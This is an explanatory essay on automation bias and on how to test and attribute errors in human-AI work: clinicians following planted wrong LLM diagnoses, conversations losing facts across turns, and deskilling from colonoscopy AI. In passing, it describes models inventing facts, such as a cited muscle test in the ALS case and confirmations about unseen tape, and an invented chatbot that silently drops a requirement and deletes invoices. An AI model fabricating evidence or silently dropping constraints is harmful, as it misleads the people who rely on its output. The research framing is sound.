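On average, the students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and only one student followed none.

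Skitka gives no unaided figure for commission errors, reasoning that nobody can follow an instruction they never received. But people without an aid can still take the same wrong action for other reasons, and a test should count how often they do. In this experiment they almost never did, judging by their average scores. This baseline matters more in medicine, where a doctor can easily reach a wrong diagnosis without an aid.

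The paper's abstract states that the unaided students outperformed the others. That is true of the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.7 correct responses and the unaided 83.7, because the aid helped when it was right. The averages allow a rough estimate of how unreliable the aid could become before it did more harm than good:

- gain from each correct prompt: (83.03 − 71.85) ÷ 88 = 0.13 correct responses
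- loss from each silent failure: (2.44 − 0.18) ÷ 6 = 0.38
- loss from each wrong instruction: 3.92 ÷ 6 = 0.65

If the two kinds of fault are equally common, the aid's gains and losses balance when it is faulty on about 20% of events, compared with 12% in the experiment. This estimate assumes that people would trust a less reliable aid just as much, which is unlikely. Still, a group can show strong automation bias and perform better with the aid than without it.

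The six unannounced events may have been easier than the 88 ordinary ones, or scored more leniently, since any response to them counted as noticing. The unaided students missed only 3% of the six but failed to respond correctly to 18% of the 88. Later experimenters can avoid this weakness in the design by rotating the faults, so that each case comes with faulty advice for some participants and correct advice for others.

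Asking people how much they trust an aid cannot replace this kind of test. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a related simulation in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after receiving a false message about an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

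### Attention and workload

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this research and argued that attention links the two kinds of error. Complacency, which roughly means checking an automated system too little, appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The review found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

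A test in a quiet room with a single task may miss much of the problem. To measure the effect of workload, an experimenter can keep the cases and the advice the same and give some participants a second task. If the extra task causes many more misses among people with the aid than among people without it, the aided group was probably relying on the aid to monitor what they had stopped checking themselves. If misses rise equally in both groups, the participants simply had too much to do.

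A person who makes an error of commission may never have looked at the evidence against the advice, may have looked and discounted it, or may have looked without taking it in. Researchers can identify those who never looked by logging which test results each doctor opened. Asking the other doctors afterwards what the results were can help separate those who discounted the evidence from those who didn't take it in. Moving a contrary result to the top of the screen might help a doctor who never opened it, but would do little for one who read it and trusted the advice more.

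Errors of omission are harder to interpret, because the absence of a flag is often good evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose 10% of the suspicious spots on a set of scans are cancers, and an aid flags 95% of cancers and 10% of harmless spots. If the aid doesn't flag a spot, the chance that it is cancer falls from 10% to about 0.6%. A reader who then examines the spot less closely is using the aid sensibly, but will still occasionally miss a cancer. A single miss is therefore weak evidence of bias, and the comparison with unaided people has to cover many cases. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that terms like "over-reliance" can misdescribe what causes such errors and lead to remedies that don't work, such as more training.

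In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that teaching students about both kinds of error reduced only one of them. Students taught this way followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results are broadly consistent with this, since even the better-trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Reporting only a combined error rate would have hidden the fact that training helped with one kind of error.

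### Physicians and flawed diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted errors in a language model's medical advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

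*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case with a planted error. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electrical test of the muscles that was not in the case file. The planted error is well made because a physician could catch it by checking the file.

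The main outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings for and against each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the final diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

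These figures probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects the case it concerns. Both groups received correct advice in three of the six cases. If the averages cover all six, and the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been even larger.

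However, correct advice may have raised one group's scores, and wrong advice may have lowered the other's. Separating these effects requires an unaided group, which the trial did not have. If physicians without AI would have averaged 80%, then about 5 of the 11.6 points were a benefit that the second group missed and about 7 were harm. If they would have averaged 73%, the wrong advice did no harm overall, and the second group gained nothing from the model.

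The trial also cannot show whether the training worked, because every physician had taken the course, as Bihorac points out. Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the training made no difference, but the physicians might have done much worse without it.

Other experiments have included the missing comparison with unaided performance. In a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. They were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked unaided. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked two groups to classify the same 60 simulated tissue samples, one with advice and one without. The advice was wrong on all ten samples with a particular mix of dark and light cells and correct on the other 50, so the experimenters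 could look for mistakes on those ten.

The proportion of planted errors also affects what a test can show. In Qazi's trial, half of the recommendations given to the flawed group were wrong (three cases), a rate that should make an attentive user suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues tried to avoid suspicion in a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The supposed AI was right on the first ten, to establish its credibility, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when its suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience gave them some protection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes another study in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced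 doctors did.

Even 12 errors in 40 is far more than most people would tolerate from a tool at work. A realistic error rate makes the test much longer. If a model errs once in a hundred cases, a participant must work through about 600 cases to encounter six errors.

### The same mistake from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that wrong information from any source may have the same effect. A doctor who reads "ALS" in a referral letter may also stop considering myasthenia gravis. If so, Qazi's trial measured how misleading information affects diagnosis, and it may not have mattered that the information came from an AI.

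The objection calls for another control, in which some participants receive exactly the same wrong advice but believe that a human wrote it. They need correct advice under both labels too, since a label might simply make people follow all advice more. Suppose a trial with five groups produced these average scores:

| Advice | Labelled as AI | Labelled as a colleague's |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86 | 85 |
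| Wrong | 62 | 66 |
| None | 75 (no label) | 75 (same group) |

Wrong advice lowered scores by 13 points when it was labeled as coming from an AI and by 9 points when it was labeled as coming from a human. Only four of the 13 points would therefore depend on the label, and the other nine would come from wrong advice in general. If the two wrong-advice groups had scored the same, the experiment would have shown no effect specific to automation.

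The experimenter should also give participants the same information about how accurate each source is. Otherwise they may reasonably trust one source more than the other. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) used a related design to compare AI signals with established decision-support tools while holding accuracy constant. The 372 participants, all Danish primary care physicians, made decisions about urinary tract infections before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. A version with planted errors and a colleague as the other source would test the objection directly.

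Because that test would use identical wording, it would isolate the effect of the label but miss the effect of writing style. Language models tend to write fluent, confident and detailed answers, while a hurried colleague might write "?ALS". An additional group could receive the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's usual style, which would show whether the AI's style causes harm that the label does not.

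The objection seems right about what Qazi's trial can establish, but it has limited practical consequences. A hospital that gives its doctors a chatbot has added a source of wrong information, even if doctors would have believed a colleague just as readily. Whether the AI label is responsible matters more for choosing a remedy. If it is, changing how the interface presents the source might help. If any wrong suggestion would mislead doctors as much, it makes more sense to help them test all suggestions against the evidence.

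### When outcomes contradict the advice

A doctor at work may see what happens to a patient and correct a wrong diagnosis, but a written case doesn't offer that chance. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn from patients' outcomes that an AI was wrong. In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

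The classification had no bearing on whether patients recovered, with or without the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

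| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the evidence harder to interpret. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover and about 14 of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. Counting recoveries would therefore have seemed to confirm the label. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered at the same rate in both groups.

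That excuse did not apply in the second experiment, because about 21 patients in each group recovered regardless of treatment. A typical physician left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them get better, but the average rating for that group was still 47.

The label probably explains only part of why the physicians overrated the drug. The patients differed in nothing but their labels, so the labels caused the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings. But people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, so the physicians might have overrated the drug even without AI. A group that saw no labels would have shown how much physicians overrate the drug on their own.

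The experiments also did not compare an AI label with a human one. An earlier study by the same team used nearly the same task with members of the public, did not attribute the classification to an AI, and found the same pattern. This gives some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection, though the two studies differed in their participants as well as the label.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the system had been tested, and medicine trains doctors to follow established classifications. This defence is more convincing for the first few patients than for the last. In the first experiment, the physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability did not predict how often they treated patients. This is another reason not to rely on questionnaires.

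### Keeping the model's fault separate

When a model misdiagnoses myasthenia gravis as ALS and cites a test that nobody performed, that is a component failure whatever the doctor does next. A study that plants such an error imitates this kind of failure. Only the doctor's failure to catch the error can count as an interaction error, and only if the doctor had the means to catch it and acted reasonably. If nothing in the patient's file contradicted the diagnosis, the study would measure only the model's fault.

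Some tests for omission errors involve no fault in the model. Suppose a heart monitor isn't designed to warn of heart attacks, and people who have one call an ambulance less often during a heart attack than people who don't. The whole difference would come from the interaction, because the monitor worked as specified. If a monitor is supposed to give a warning and doesn't, that is a component failure and should be reported separately in the results.

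Chanda and colleagues' counts show what separate reporting looks like:

| What happened | Decisions | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gave a wrong answer | 92 of 736 | Component failure |
| The physician was already wrong | 44 of those 92 | The physician's own error, which the AI did not correct |
| The physician changed a right answer to a wrong one | 17 of the other 48 | Failure to catch the AI's error |
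| The physician kept the right answer | 31 of the other 48 | Error caught |

The 17 most closely match what a planted-error test measures. A test that looked only at planted errors would miss the 61 decisions in which physicians wrongly overruled the AI. Tests should therefore also record how often people reject correct advice, as Guo and colleagues' reliance formulas require.

In a planted-error test, the experimenter chooses how often the model is wrong, so the real model's error rate has to be measured on ordinary cases. Suppose wrong advice causes 30 extra mistakes per 100 cases in which it is given, compared with unaided people, and the real model is wrong in 5% of cases. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.30, or 15 extra mistakes per 1,000 cases. Halving either the model's error rate or the rate at which wrong advice misleads people would halve that number. Each extra mistake requires both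 a model error and a person who fails to catch it, so the report should give both rates and not divide the blame by percentage.

This estimate assumes that planted errors resemble real ones, which they may not. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) summarises a JAMA Internal Medicine paper arguing that clinicians' reasoning errors and chatbots' errors add to each other rather than cancel out. That could happen because a chatbot's mistake causes the clinician's, as in the 17 decisions above, or because the same cases are hard for both.

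The dermatology data suggest that physicians and the AI tend to err on the same cases. The physicians' first answers were wrong 48% of the time when the AI was wrong, against 27% when it was right. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong about 27 times, but this happened 44 times. A test that plants errors in randomly chosen cases won't reproduce this overlap, so it will overestimate how many of a real model's errors a clinician could catch. It may also overestimate how many new mistakes the advice causes, since many clinicians would have been wrong on hard cases anyway.

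It is therefore better to test with mistakes the model actually made, and to give the same cases to an unaided group. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of them, and did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. This measures how well people catch errors when they are looking for them. To measure how often they would act on such errors in ordinary work, a test has to ask them for a diagnosis and let them decide whether to check the model's output, as Qazi's trial did. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar set of six cases to test a remedy.

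## Finding where a conversation lost information

An experimenter who plants an error in a model's advice knows where to look for it. In an ordinary chat, the advice depends on what the user types, so an investigator has to work out from the transcript what led to a bad outcome. As in the chats that Chang and colleagues collected, the final answer does not show whether the user rejected a correct reply or never received one. To find out, the investigator can list the facts that a correct answer depended on and follow each one through the transcript until it disappears.

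### Reading the transcript

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Work out the correct answer and list the facts it depended on. Include anything the user had to know to use the answer safely.
2. For each fact, mark the message that first stated it and any message that asked for it.
3. Mark which replies used it. A reply can repeat a fact and then ignore it, so check the content of the answer.
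4. Mark whether the other side understood it. The model's next reply usually shows how it interpreted a fact. For the user, look at what they typed or did next, or ask them.
5. Find the earliest loss that nobody repaired before the harm occurred.

The list in the first step should be short. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) wrote such lists for 504 simulated conversations and labelled each conversation as unanswerable until the user had revealed every fact on its list. Eight people audited the results and found lists padded with requirements that only confirmed a default. An investigator with a padded list will find losses that made no difference. A simple check for each fact is whether the correct answer would change if the fact were different.

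In a spoken conversation, the model may also receive something different from what the user said. In an example from *τ-Voice* (2026), a voice agent mishears a customer's name because of background noise and an unfamiliar accent. A transcript made from the agent's side would show a name the customer didn't say.

### An invented example

Suppose Lena, who runs a small online shop, asks a chatbot for a script that deletes files older than 90 days from her orders folder. The first script fails, so she tells the chatbot she uses a Mac, and it corrects the script. In her third message, she mentions that the invoices subfolder has to stay for tax reasons, and the next version skips that folder. She then asks it to make the script run every night and keep a log. The chatbot rewrites the script but leaves out the line that skips the invoices. Near the end of a long reply, it recommends a trial run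 that lists the files without deleting them. Lena schedules the script without doing the trial run, and that night it deletes two years of invoices.

| Fact | Stated | Asked for | Used | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files older than 90 days can go | Lena's 1st message | No need | All four replies | Yes |
| The computer is a Mac | Lena's 2nd message | Never | Replies 2 to 4 | Yes |
| The invoices must stay | Lena's 3rd message | Never | Reply 3 only | Yes, in reply 3 |
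| The script needs a trial run | The chatbot's 4th reply | Never | Lena skipped it | Unclear |

Lena mentioned the Mac late, but she repaired that loss in her second message, before it did any harm. The earliest unrepaired loss is a component failure in the fourth reply, where the chatbot dropped a requirement that it had already applied once. Someone who worked backwards from the deleted invoices would first reach the trial run that Lena skipped, and might stop there and blame her. The trial run was a safeguard that failed, possibly because it came at the end of a long reply.

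The transcript may not show whether Lena overlooked the advice or read it and took the risk, so the investigator should ask her. The investigator can also put all of Lena's requirements into one message and send it to the same model several times. If the scripts then keep the invoices, the model can do the task, and something about receiving the requirements in stages made it fail.

### Facts the model had but did not use

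Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison on a large scale in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The melting is the last piece in the list, and a model that answers before the user reveals it will give three hours and then have to correct its answer.

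Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split over several messages than when the model received the original in one. Splitting the instruction could have lost or garbled some information, so the team also sent all the pieces together as a bulleted list. Models then kept 95.1% of their original performance, which suggests that most of the drop comes from spreading the pieces over several messages and little from their wording.

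The team ran each instruction ten times under each condition, which let them separate two kinds of decline. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs differed by about 50 points on average, even though the conversations contained the same facts. One successful rerun of a failed chat is therefore weak evidence that the model was not at fault.

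Laban and colleagues identified four behaviors that seem to cause the decline. Models propose full answers too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They also rely on their own earlier wrong answers, write overly long replies that introduce more assumptions, and give too little weight to the middle of the conversation, where Lena mentioned her invoices.

A further test supports the idea that the model's earlier replies interfere with later ones. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the pieces came together and 59.1 when they came one at a time. When the user ended a piecemeal conversation by restating everything, it scored 76.6. This recovered only a little over half of the loss, even though the model then had every requirement in its latest message. The practical advice is to ask the model for a summary of the requirements and take it to a new chat.

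These losses are hard to blame on the user. The simulated user revealed every piece of the instruction if the conversation lasted long enough, and could answer a clarifying question with the relevant piece. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues also explain that they counted a model's best attempt in each conversation, which gave conversations an advantage over single messages. Most real requests are less gradual than one piece per message, but in a smaller test with two models, the problem appeared even when the instruction was split into just two pieces. It did not appear in translation, where each new message adds sentences to translate and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. An investigator should suspect this kind of loss mainly when a late fact changes the whole answer.

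Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training five models to hold back during the early messages and then answer as they would have answered a single complete message. It concludes that the gap caused by incomplete instructions can largely be closed. If so, the loss is mostly an avoidable defect of the models.

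### Guiding a user who controls part of the system

Sometimes the user has to do part of the work as well as supply facts. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with technical support for mobile phones. An AI agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can check the phone or turn off airplane mode. Another language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone. The agent succeeds if the phone works at the end.

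On 114 of these tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 34% of the time, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. To measure how much of the difficulty came from dealing with the customer, the team ran a version in which the agent controlled the phone itself. Having to guide a user lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25, so they must have solved about 52% and 67% of the tasks on their own. Of GPT-4.1's 66 failures per hundred tasks, roughly 48 were failures of reasoning that would have happened without a user, and the other 18 came from having to work through the user.

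The 18-point gap reflects more than communication. In the version without a user, the agent also received a ticket that summarised the problem and stated what would count as success, which a customer might never have said. The simulated customer also caused some failures. Reviewers found that it made errors in eight of 50 phone-support conversations, and in three of those the errors made the task impossible. The gap was smaller on tasks that needed many actions, where agents did badly even without a user.

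In a third version, the agent received the full list of correct actions and only had to carry them out with the customer. Both models did better with the list, and o4-mini improved more. The same test is useful for investigating a single failure, because if an agent still fails with the list, its reasoning about the problem is unlikely to be the cause.

These scores are now far out of date. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists top scores of about 99% on the phone-support tasks. A model that succeeds 99% of the time while guiding a customer could gain at most one percentage point by working alone, so this test can no longer separate the two kinds of failure for the best models. Those models can guide the simulated customer, but that doesn't establish that they can guide real ones. Researchers can test this by replacing the simulator with people, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap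 in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) did with an earlier version of the benchmark.

Harder successors exist, but they add other difficulties. Barres (2026) reports that the best score on one of them, τ-Knowledge, rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% in May. Sierra's *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice* explains that agents in that test have to find what they need in a company's disorganised internal documents. A low score could reflect poor searching as easily as poor communication.

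### Failures that nobody mentions

Investigating a failed conversation requires knowing that it failed. Potts and Sudhof took the old prompts they replayed, described earlier, from a much larger analysis of 100,000 English-language chats. An AI annotator marked 62,557 of those chats as failures. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, while 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. A company that investigates only the chats in which users complain or correct the model would miss most of its failures, so it should also read a random sample.

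The 79% needs some care because 63% of the chats contained only one message from the user, and someone who gets a bad reply and leaves has no later message in which to object. Among chats with more than one user message, where people had the chance to complain, the share of invisible failures was still high, at 50%.

The annotation method can also introduce errors. Several models first tagged each message for signs such as user frustration or an AI's implicit refusal. The annotator then judged the chat only from a summary of the tags. Two AI annotators working this way agreed on whether and how a chat had failed in 94% of cases, compared with 86% when they read the transcripts directly. But both read the same summaries, so their agreement is weak evidence that either was right.

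Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight recurring patterns. The most common is the walkaway, in which the user leaves abruptly without explanation. The silent mismatch, in which the AI pursues a different goal from the user's, is also very common, as is the confidence trap, in which the user accepts a wrong answer that the AI presents with complete confidence. The contradiction unravel, in which the AI confidently contradicts itself, often accompanies the confidence trap. The others are the drift, the death spiral, the partial recovery and the mystery failure, a leftover category of only ten chats.

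An investigator can use the patterns to decide where to start reading. For example, a silent mismatch suggests that a fact about the user's goal went missing early. A walkaway is much less informative because it shows where the conversation stopped but not which fact was lost.

Newer models failed far less often in the replay of single-message prompts, which is good evidence that they handle an imperfect first message better. The replay does not show how the conversations would have continued. If a newer model asks what the user meant, the user might answer, ignore the question or give up, and the conversation recovers only if they answer. A flawed reply might also do no harm if the user would have corrected it in the next message.

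The finding that most of the remaining failures were still invisible means little, because a failure could hardly become visible without a second message from the user. Patterns that develop over several messages, such as the drift and the death spiral, also had almost no chance to appear. The similar mix of patterns in old and new models therefore covers only the kinds of failure that can occur within one exchange.

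One problem was more common in the replay. The annotators flagged 17.2% of the original replies for delivering more than the user wanted, and 27.9% of the replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Extra material can be harmless, but it can also hide a question that the user needs to answer.

### Questions that users did not notice

Google researchers encountered this problem while developing a health assistant that asks for missing details. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 people who asked about their own health. In the first, ten participants compared a version that answered at once with one that asked questions for several turns before answering. Eight preferred the second version, and all ten answered at least one of its questions.

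The second study tested a revised assistant that gave an immediate answer and asked its questions in the same reply. Only one of ten participants answered any of the questions directly. The replies were long, and the questions appeared in the middle or at the end. Participants often failed to notice them or thought they were optional, and one described them as "rhetorical questions to consider". The procedure above would count the facts in these questions as asked for, even though the user did not understand the request. Software that only counted the model's questions would miss this problem.

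The researchers then trained the assistant to put its questions in a consistent place, and tried a layout with the answer in a separate column. In the final study, 130 people used both this assistant and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ordinary model asked nothing in 90.1% of its first replies, while the new assistant asked specific clarifying questions in 87.7%. Participants answered such questions far more often with the new assistant, and their conversations about symptoms averaged 4.96 turns instead of 3.29. They preferred it for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions and how well it fitted their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future.

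The study measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether the advice was correct. People can prefer longer, more personal replies even when they are no more accurate. Sayres and colleagues also acknowledge that they changed the model and the layout together, so we can't tell from the final study which change made people answer. A test that kept the model the same and moved only the questions would show whether the layout was responsible.

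### Whether failing to ask is the model's fault

Doctors learn to take a patient's history because patients often don't know which details matter. The standard suggested earlier for the ibuprofen case was what a competent person in the same role would do. By that standard, a health chatbot's failure to ask is often a component failure. Current models fall well short of it. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, descriptions of symptoms that were sometimes too vague to act on. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 19.0% of their replies. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%.

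Those figures probably understate how often the models asked questions. The scoring assigned one action to each reply, so a reply that recommended seeing a doctor and then asked two questions could count only as a recommendation. Hua and colleagues also limited the length of replies, which may have cut off questions at the end. But users may overlook questions that come at the end of a reply. In the researchers' example, someone writes only that they feel dizzy, and ChatGPT gives first-aid advice, a long list of emergency signs and several possible causes before it asks whether the person can walk steadily.

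The effect of a short instruction makes it harder to decide where the fault lies. Under the narrow boundary drawn earlier, the operator's standing instructions are outside the model, so an operator who could have told the model to ask clarifying questions but didn't may share responsibility. The success of extra training in *Found in Conversation* does not prove a breach, just as a successful switch to a better model would not. Some requests also don't need a clarifying question, and some participants in Google's second study preferred the ordinary model because their questions needed no narrowing down.

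Asking the user for missing information may also be pointless. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, recorded 73 patients practising wound care with a voice assistant that a researcher operated behind the scenes. Of the 160 questions that needed a response, 41.9% depended on something the written procedure could not supply, such as "Is this the tape?", asked about an object the assistant couldn't see. When the researchers replayed the questions to language models, some confirmed that the unseen object was the right one. Making up a missing fact in this way is a fault in the model. A medical expert's reference responses often described the item instead, so that patients could check for themselves and the assistant didn't need to ask anything. The assistant could also ask what the label says, and if neither it nor the patient can find out, it should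 say so.

These distinctions suggest the following findings:

| What the investigator finds | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The user stated the fact, and the model did not use it | Component failure |
| A competent person in the model's role would have asked, and the model did not | Component failure, unless the specification excluded asking |
| The model asked, but most users would overlook the question | Interaction error, unless the specification covers the layout of replies |
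| The model asked clearly, and this user did not answer | The user's omission, once the investigator has checked why |
| Neither side could reasonably have known that the fact mattered | Interaction error |

People will argue most about the second row, because chatbot specifications rarely state when a model must ask. The likely harm from a wrong guess should weigh heavily in judging whether the chatbot should have asked. If Lena had never mentioned her invoices, a careful system administrator would still have asked what else was in the folder before writing a script to delete its contents permanently, so the chatbot should have asked too. If she had wanted a script that only listed old files, the chatbot could reasonably have written it without asking. If her accounting program had stored the only copies of her invoices among the order files, under names that neither she nor the chatbot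 could recognise, a question about the folder would probably not have saved them, and the error would be classed as one of interaction.

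## Tracking the effects of repeated use

Lena's transcript contains the whole failure, from the dropped requirement to the deleted invoices. Other errors build up over weeks, even though each session looks acceptable. A doctor who has become less watchful still finds most growths, and even watchful doctors miss some. A chatbot that agrees a little too readily with a doubtful idea may do no visible harm that day.

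To detect the effects of repeated use, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly, including when they work without the AI, because its help can hide a decline in what they can do alone. They also need a comparison group that never used the AI, since changes in workload, patients or season can also affect the results. Few studies so far have met all of these requirements.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

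In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

Regular help could lower this rate in stages. First, the endoscopist learns that the software usually marks what matters and searches the screen less actively. This habit persists on days without the software, so growths go unnoticed. Over time, the ability to recognise subtle growths may also fade for lack of practice, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. Vigilance might return within days of losing the software, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

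Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a decline in endoscopists' skill at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same endoscopists continued to do some examinations without it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

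The team compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

The main objection is that no centre went without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. He also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habits was more plausible.

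Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the rise in numbers. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The mix of patients may therefore have changed along with the pace of work. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which could be partly regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

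Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate in examinations with the software on was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time. The doctors may also have become so much less watchful that the software could not make up for it.

If the second explanation is right, it affects how researchers should read other trials. The software seems to raise results by about 3 points compared with unassisted examinations in the same months, but to lower them by about 3 points compared with the doctors' earlier work. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because using it has already lowered their unassisted results.

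### Later studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had detection software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced endoscopists, this rate was 28.3% before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after removal. Neither group's unassisted rate changed significantly between the first and last phases.

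*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that installed adenoma-detection software in half of its examination rooms for three years. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without the software were similar. Unassisted detection did not decline, and endoscopists who had started with high detection rates continued to improve.

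| Study | When unassisted work took place | Doctors who never had the software | Unassisted detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On days when the software was off, in the first months of use | None | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | After the software's removal | None | No significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues | In rooms without the software, over three years | None | No decline |

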